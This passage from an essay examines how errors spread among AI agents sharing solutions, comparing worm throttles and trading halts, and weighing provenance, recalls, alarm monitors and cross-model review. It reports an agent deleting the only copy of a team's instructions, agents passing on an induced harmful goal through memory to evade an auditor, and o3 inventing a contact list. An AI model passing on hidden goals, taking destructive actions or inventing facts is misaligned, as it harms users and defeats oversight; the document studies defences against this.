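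The throttle helped much less when only some machines had it. On a test network of 16 machines, the Nimda worm infected all of them in just over 20 minutes when none had the throttle. Installing it on a quarter or a half of the machines did not slow the worm. With the throttle on three-quarters, Nimda infected about half the machines in the same time and still hadn't reached all 16 after 70 minutes. It couldn't spread at all when every machine had the throttle. Throttles on half the machines did still cut the worm's network traffic by more than half.

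### What would the equivalent be for agents?

A deployment could keep a short list of sources it already takes solutions from, and hold solutions from any new source in a queue. It could limit its own messages in the same way. Williamson later designed a throttle for email, which is closer to how agents share. It relies on a spreading virus sending messages much faster than a person does, and to different addresses.

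Such a throttle could stop an agent that suddenly sends the same text to everyone it can reach, but it would not stop the payment retry from spreading, because each shop's agent adopts just one retry, from a store it uses every day. A correct fix spreads the same way, so an agent's rate of adoption doesn't show whether the fix is sound.

The agents on OpenAI's message board would also have stayed under a rate limit set to catch worms, because they sent an average of only about 60 messages and files each over roughly five days. The number of agents that adopted one particular method was more revealing. Capping that number requires counting adoptions of the same solution across many deployments, whereas Williamson's throttle needs only data on a single computer's own activity.

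Who could count adoptions depends on who controls the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems governed by one organisation, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can cap adoptions among its own agents. Companies with separate stores would have to share their counts. In an open environment, an agent can take the retry from any of hundreds of copied repositories, and no single operator can limit them all. The results for worms in partly throttled networks suggest that a cap covering half the routes might hardly slow an error, though agents and worms differ too much to assume that the exact share would be the same.

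### Automatic halts

An automatic halt stops adoption when a measurement crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to decide. For example, a store could freeze every entry at its hundredth adoption until someone examines it. This would also freeze good fixes, especially just after a popular library changes and thousands of deployments need the same repair. A halt could instead depend on faults, such as an unusual number of identical charges at the payment provider. That would identify bad solutions more accurately, but only once the faults show up in the data.

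OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing a serious alert works partly like a halt, because failing to respond no longer counts as a decision to let the work continue. A person still has to stop the work.

Stock exchanges have used halts for much longer. US exchanges introduced them in 1988, after the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6% in one day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and their industry advisers, describes how often the thresholds needed changing. The exchanges originally halted trading when the index fell by 250 points, which was then 12%. By October 1997 the threshold was 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was only 4.5%. A fall of that size halted trading that month, prices fell further when trading resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day. Regulators' staff concluded that the thresholds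 were far too low.

The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at 10%. In May 2010 the index fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered the thresholds. Trading now stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, a broader index, falls 7% from the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13% and for the rest of the day at 20%.

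A store that freezes entries after a fixed number of adoptions would have the same problem as it grew. A limit of 100 adoptions is 1% of 10,000 deployments but 0.01% of a million, and at that size nearly every useful fix would reach the limit and be frozen.

### Do trading halts calm markets?

US trading halted four times in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group found that prices quickly became about as steady after each halt as on other days in that turbulent period, and it concluded that the halts had helped without causing harm. But prices might have settled anyway, and the exchanges were judging their own system. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison group and found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, though the halts seemed to help stabilise the market overall.

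The main argument against halts is that people act faster when they expect one. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled investors who know they cannot sell during a halt. In the model, some investors sell early as prices approach the threshold, which pushes prices down and makes the halt more likely. Data on trading in US stock futures fitted this "magnet effect". The Working Group disagrees that the 7% and 13% thresholds have this effect, partly because prices in March 2020 kept falling after the 7% halts and then settled at levels unrelated to either threshold.

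China's experience was much worse. According to Fortune (2016), its new system stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Shares fell 7% on the Monday and Thursday of one week, and the regulator suspended the system, judging that it did more harm than good. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports Chen's argument that China set its threshold too low for a market with large everyday swings. Chen recommends that regulators look for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices.

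Agents might also hurry if they expected a halt, as some on the July board did when they expected a restart. An agent that knows a store will freeze an entry at 100 adoptions has a reason to adopt the entry before checking it. Operators could reduce this incentive by keeping the threshold secret, as the German exchange Deutsche Börse does with the size of the price movement that interrupts trading in a share.

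Some of the best evidence for trading pauses comes from individual shares on the Tokyo exchange. The exchange sets its price limits in yen, so the percentage change that triggers a pause varies with a share's price. Kasahara and Yamada's *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (2026) uses this variation to separate the effect of a pause from the effect of the turmoil that caused it. Among the 500 largest companies, pauses made prices steadier afterwards. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently been falling, particularly when the whole market was falling.

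In *How effective are trading pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) found the opposite effect on later volatility in the US. Pauses helped traders work out a price during the break, but prices became less stable afterwards. Kasahara and Yamada point out that this study compared pauses with similar price movements from before the pause rules existed, so other changes in the market may have affected the result. The question remains open, but the Tokyo data show why a pause might help. Traders could still submit orders while the exchange held back trades, and new orders on the opposite side moved the price back.

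A knowledge store could use the same arrangement. Freezing an entry would stop new adoption but still let agents and people report faults and attach evidence. Hiding the entry would also stop adoption, but it would cut off the reports that could settle whether the fix is safe.

### What delay costs

Any limit that slows errors also slows correct solutions. At five adoptions an hour, a fix for a security fault that attackers are already exploiting would take 12 weeks to reach every shop. An operator could let urgent fixes skip the queue, but the claim of urgency needs checking. If an entry could skip the queue because of its wording alone, so could an error presented as an urgent security fix. Agents in the *From Spark to Fire* experiments seldom resisted errors presented that way.

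Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents. Let *p* be the chance that a new solution is faulty, *H* the harm it would do if released immediately, *v* the daily value of a correct solution to all users together, and *D* the delay in days. If the delay is certain to expose a fault before release, it pays when

pH > (1 − p)vD.

If the 9,100 double charges would cost $10 each to sort out, the total harm is $91,000. With 5% of solutions faulty, a two-day delay is then worthwhile only if a correct solution is worth less than about $2,400 a day, or 24 cents per shop. Many fixes would be worth more than that. If the fix that deletes old files costs $200,000 for each of the five shops that lose their order history, the total harm is $1 million. That justifies the same delay for a solution worth up to about $26,000 a day, 11 times as much.

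Limits can also move sharing elsewhere. In *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, Clapham, Gomber and Panz examined 2,337 interruptions in German share trading, during which investors could still trade the same shares on other markets. Trading on those markets almost stopped, apparently because traders relied on the main exchange for a reliable price. The paper also cites a study of US shares in which trading elsewhere increased when the main exchange stopped. Agents seem more likely to behave like the US traders, because a fix copied from a repository works as well as one from a store. OpenAI's agents set up a new board within three days of losing the old one. If a cap pushes agents into private messages, the operator also loses the count that the cap depends on.

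The extra time helps only if someone uses it. OpenAI's staff saw the earlier board in June but let the agents carry on. A store with a long review queue could hold an entry for ten days and then release it to everyone unread. For a waiting period to work, a named person needs to be responsible for checking the entry for faults during that time, and the entry should stay private until they have.

### Matching the limit to the harm

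These differences suggest that limits should vary by solution. The proposals in this table follow from the calculations above. The worm tests and trading studies did not involve agents sharing solutions, so they can't confirm that the proposals would work.

| What the solution does | Example | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads data | Retrying a request for an exchange rate | A high cap, with a halt if faults increase |
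| Makes changes that people can reverse | The payment retry | A small trial that lasts longer than complaints take to arrive, then wider stages |
| Makes changes that nobody can reverse | Deleting old files | Human approval in each deployment |
| Closes a security hole that attackers are using | Repairing a login check | Quick expert review, then stages of a few hours |
| Withdraws an earlier solution | Removing the payment retry | No cap |

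Withdrawals need to be exempt from the cap, which would otherwise slow the response as much as the spread of the error. At five shops an hour, removing the retry from 270 shops would take more than two days. A correction that contains new code should still go through a trial, since that code may have its own faults.

The operator should assign a solution to a row based on what its code can do, such as charge a card, delete a file or use a password. The agent's own label is less reliable, because an agent that overlooked the risk of a double charge would probably describe its retry as harmless.

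Irreversible solutions need human approval because a trial would probably miss the harm. If the file-deleting fix destroys order histories in five of 10,000 shops, a trial in 20 shops has about a 1% chance of including one of them. A developer could avoid most of the danger by having the fix move old files to a holding folder for 30 days before deleting them. An affected shop would then have a month to notice its order history was missing and restore it.

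## Can monitoring and recall keep up with the spread?

Suppose the store caps adoption at five shops an hour, so that about 270 shops have the payment retry when an engineer traces a complaint to it. Someone still has to carry out a *recall*, which withdraws a solution from every deployment that adopted it. This requires *provenance*, a record of where the solution came from, who checked it and which deployments took it.

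### What the record must hold

| Record | For the payment retry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The agent that proposed it, its model, its owner and the session | An engineer fixes one shop and never finds the shared entry |
| Evidence | A passing test against a simulated provider that never answered | Reviewers can't see that nobody tried it with a real bank |
| Versions | The original note, a rewritten loop, a shorter rule in a skill file | Deleting the original leaves the altered copies |
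| Adopters | 270 shops, with the time each one started and stopped using it | The operator has to warn all 10,000 shops |
| Outcomes | Test results, and the number of charges per order | Confirmations pile up while double charges go unseen |

Today's stores, including cq, record little of this. Reid and colleagues recommend logging the whole chain of agents' actions and messages, including how each agent interpreted what it received. Such a log would show, for example, that one shop's agent took the advice about payments to cover refunds too. They also recommend giving each running agent, not just each product or model, an identifier linked to a named owner. Without one, an engineer may learn that a coding agent proposed the retry but not know whom to ask about it.

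A record of origin can also keep agents from mistaking invented information for fact. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file named after the list, and agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A label showing that an agent had created the file without a source might have ended the search sooner.

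Detailed records of who adopted each solution reveal what software each company runs. An operator could instead publish a list of withdrawn solutions and let each deployment check it privately. Companies would reveal less, but the operator wouldn't know which of them had acted on the recall.

### Recalling the payment retry

The recall begins with one customer's complaint. An engineer at the shop finds two charges for the same order and traces them to a loop that the coding agent wrote. If the agent left the entry's identifier in the code, the engineer can report the shared entry within minutes. Otherwise, the recall probably stops here, because the code doesn't show which entry the loop came from.

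The operator's first job is to block reuse of the entry. Keeping the withdrawn entry visible, with an explanation of the double charge, can warn the next agent that proposes the same idea, whereas deleting it would leave no warning.

Then the operator has to find the shops that used the entry. Suppose the store's log records which 400 shops retrieved it but not which 270 of them used it. The operator must contact all 400, and 130 of them will search their code and find nothing.

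Copies made outside the store are harder to trace. One shop's agent might turn the entry into a skill file, a second shop might copy the file, and a third might copy the rule into its own repository. The operator can reach the third shop only by following all three links. If agents record their sources 90% of the time, independently at each step, all three links will be recorded 73% of the time. If agents record their sources half the time, that falls to about 12%.

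Missing a few copies can undo a recall. Suppose the recall reaches 95% of users, but the other 5% keep passing the retry on outside the store, where use doubles every 30 minutes. The number of users would return to its old level in about 2 hours and 10 minutes.

One remedy is to send a test with the recall notice, in which a simulated payment provider takes the money, drops the connection and then counts the charges. The test would expose the fault even if an agent had reworded the code, and it would find shops whose agents had written the same loop independently. Each shop would also need to correct its agents' memories, since an agent can relearn a deleted rule from its old logs.

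Refunds are easier when records show when a shop started and stopped using the retry. If it used the retry from 2 p.m. on Tuesday until 9 a.m. on Thursday, its staff need to check only 43 hours of orders. Without those times, they may have to check every order since the shop installed the agent.

Recording outcomes could also start the recall earlier. Without a cap, the first double charge comes about three hours after the first adoption. If every shop compared its orders with the provider's charges once an hour, someone could notice the error by the fourth hour instead of after two days. At four hours, about 250 shops would have the retry. If diagnosis and the decision still took four hours, the retry would reach about 8,700 shops before the operator acted. If good records cut those four hours to 30 minutes, it would reach about 490.

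Under the cap of five adoptions an hour, the same hourly check would limit the retry to about 50 shops even with the slow diagnosis. So recall can keep up with fast copying if adoption is capped, or if nearly every step after the first double charge is automatic.

### A day's alarms

A monitor could also look for faults before a solution harms anyone. Suppose agents submit 1,000 new solutions a day, 10 of which are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad ones but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It would raise 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones. Only about 15% of its alarms would be true, even though it would classify about 95% of all solutions correctly.

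In general, if a fraction *p* of solutions are bad, and the monitor flags a fraction *s* of the bad ones and *f* of the good ones, the share of alarms that are true is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

| Bad solutions | Good solutions wrongly flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 5% | 5% | 45 | 48 | 49% |
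| 0.1% | 5% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

The monitor is still worth having because people could check its 59 alarms in about 12 hours, at 12 minutes each, compared with 200 hours for all 1,000 solutions. But a reviewer who has just dismissed six false alarms may dismiss a real one too quickly. If reviewers recognise only 39% of silent faults, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, they would stop three or four of the nine bad solutions flagged. They should catch more if each alarm gives a specific reason.

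Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations measure this by planting known faults in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and holding back low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it.

### Which alarms should come first?

Reviewers can use how fast and how widely an entry is being adopted to decide where to start. Suppose one flagged entry has 200 users and is gaining none, while another has 10 users and doubles every 30 minutes among the 10,000 shops. Four hours later, the first still has 200 users and the second has about 2,000. It would have been better to review the second entry first, even though it started with fewer users.

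Fast growth makes waiting more harmful if the alarm is true, though it isn't evidence of a fault. A sensible priority combines the chance that a solution is bad, the number of users it will have by the time someone reviews it, and the harm each use could do. If harm were left out, the fix that deletes old files would rank last because it has only five users.

Tracking a solution's reach can also reveal that it is being used in conditions its tests didn't cover. If the record shows that an agent tested the retry only with a simulated provider, but live shops have adopted it, the monitor can raise an alarm without analyzing the code.

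The operator should count owners as well as agents, because one owner's agents can make an entry look popular. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers looking at Moltbook, a social network for agents, could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

### Can other models do the reviewing?

Language models can review solutions roughly as fast as agents write them. In an experiment reported in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review by Claude Opus 4.7 added about 74 seconds and 25 cents to a programming task. At that rate, 1,000 reviews would cost about $250 and take just over 20 hours if run one after another, or far less if run in parallel.

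A second monitor could also remove most of the false alarms. If the operator acted only when both monitors agreed, and their mistakes were independent, the 9 true alarms would fall to about 8 and the 50 false alarms to about 2.5. The second monitor would not change either number if it made the same mistakes as the first.

Measurements suggest that models often make the same mistakes. The 60% agreement figure cited earlier comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On a second set of questions, which covered 349 models, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors. When the researchers used one model to grade the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given.

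Later studies found similar patterns in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so when the vote was wrong, at least one model had usually been right. A store's operator might therefore do better to investigate one reviewer's specific objection than to let 14 approvals outvote it, although this would produce more false alarms.

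*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three equally accurate models reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

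None of these tests involved reviewing another agent's fix. Song (2026) came closer in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4, a strong model from another company, together found 56.7%. However, that was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better as a reviewer than Opus.

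Song's figures come from a single-author preprint and may not be reliable. He excluded one set of same-model reviews because he couldn't confirm that a model had produced them, and he describes the remaining same-model records as unverified. If the figures are right, the mixed pair still missed 43% of the planted errors, so the 90% detection rate in the alarm example seems optimistic.

Xiang and colleagues also found that the choice of reviewing model mattered more than having different models write and review. They had models write programs for 116 contest problems, then asked a reviewer to correct each program without running it. Claude Opus 4.7's reviews raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's programs from 71.6% to 89.7%, while GPT-5.5's reviews of its own programs raised it to 84.5%. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because the reviews fixed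 3 failing programs and broke 13 working ones. Claude's unreviewed programs passed at least as often as those from any reviewed combination.

Automated reviewers can avoid this kind of damage by raising alarms without changing the code, but they may still raise too many. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements.

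Checking fixes against a human-written specification may help more than using a different model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that model reviewers and model-written tests repeat the errors of the model that wrote the code, and that people should write down what the software must do before anyone reviews it. It cites a deployed review system in which human-written specifications raised developers' adoption of its suggestions by 90.9%, though developers can accept a wrong suggestion. For the checkout, the specification could be that no order may produce more than one charge. A program could then test every proposed fix against that rule, whichever model wrote it, but only if someone had thought of double charging beforehand.

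### Auditing what agents leave in memory

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, October 2026) tested an automated reviewer on the notes that one agent leaves for another. The researchers ran pairs of sessions in 20 scenarios with 11 models. In the first session, they gave the agent a goal that its user had not requested and would not endorse, but withheld a tool or permission it needed to act on that goal. The agent could write to a persistent memory. In the second session, a new agent had ordinary instructions, an unrelated task, the first agent's memory and the missing tool or permission.

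The researchers counted a run only if the first agent passed the goal on and the second acted on it. In one scenario, the second agent deleted a folder holding the only copy of a team's operating instructions.

Across 156 pairings of scenario and model, this happened in 71% of runs without any defence. Having an auditor running on Claude Opus 4.8 read each note before it entered the memory reduced the rate to 34%. When the researchers removed the memory tools, the rate was still 11%, because other storage persisted between sessions.

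Das and colleagues induced all of these goals, and no agent pursued them in control runs with neutral instructions. The percentages therefore show that a goal can pass between sessions this way, but they don't measure how often agents would develop or pass on such goals in normal use.

The auditor cut the rate from 48% to 14% in scenarios where the harm was obvious, but only from 68% to 40% where the harm depended on the situation. It read only the note's text, and the payment retry would give it even less evidence, because the agent that wrote the retry had no bad goal. Checking the note's provenance wouldn't show whether it was harmful either, since it came from a trusted agent in an authorised session.

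The study also shows that operators can't wait for old notes to lose their influence. The researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the second. In five of the eight cases where the memory grew substantially, the goal stayed about as effective as at the start. In another of the eight, an intervening agent recognised the note as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, after which the goal had no effect. Changing the model often didn't help, since in half of the pairs tested, a different model followed the inherited note at least as often as the original did.

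Das and colleagues suggest checking, just before an agent acts, whether its current task justifies the action. For the payment retry, that could mean refusing to release any code that charges a card until the code has passed the double-charge test. The check would cover code from every source, including memories and files that no auditor had read.

### Who can order a recall?

A company that runs all the affected deployments can order a recall itself if it has given someone the authority. Reid and colleagues warn against letting reviewers approve agents' work without also letting them stop an agent, revoke its access or reverse its actions. The order must also reach agents in the middle of a job. In their invented example, a buyer lowers a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the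 new limit. Similarly, an agent that checks the list of withdrawn solutions only when it starts a task could install the payment retry hours after the retry was recalled.

If the 270 shops belong to different companies that share a store, the store's operator can freeze the entry but can't change the shops' code. The companies would have to agree in advance on who may declare a recall, how quickly they must respond and what evidence is enough. One credible report might justify a freeze. An order to change live checkouts should require a confirmed double charge, because a mistaken recall could break shops that attach a key to every payment.

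Reid and colleagues recommend that such agreements require members to report incidents to one another and plan a joint response. They also propose a shared log in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions. A company can't later deny having made a record it signed, though the signature doesn't prove that the record is true.

Nobody has that authority over shops that took the retry from public repositories. A registry can remove its own copy and tell users. But according to Reid and colleagues, no operator can coordinate a withdrawal across registries, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for ordering a wide halt. The AI Village's operators eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading invented information, but only from their own platform.

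Agent identifiers would help people contact adopters, but coverage is patchy. Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but people who host their own agents have no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues, drawing on South and colleagues' *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), explain that the technical standards are mature but that no widely trusted body issues credentials under them. Credentials are also hard to cancel, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might accept them. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

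Existing public incident databases wouldn't fill the gap, because they mostly collect harms that have already become public, and companies may want to keep the rest quiet to protect their reputations. A shop that caught the retry after one double charge would probably fix it and tell nobody, although its report could have protected hundreds of others. A useful report could be short, with the solution's identifier (if it has one), the conditions in which it fails, and a test that exposes the fault.

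The payment provider may have more power to stop duplicate charges than any store or registry. Every charge passes through its systems, so it could refuse requests that lack an idempotency key, or hold a second identical charge until the customer confirms it. Either measure would protect shops that no recall could find, including those whose agents invented the retry on their own. The first would interrupt older checkouts that have never used keys, and the second would delay some genuine repeat purchases, so the provider would need to warn shops beforehand. No single party could similarly block the fix that deletes old files, so each shop would have to protect itself with backups that its agents can't erase.
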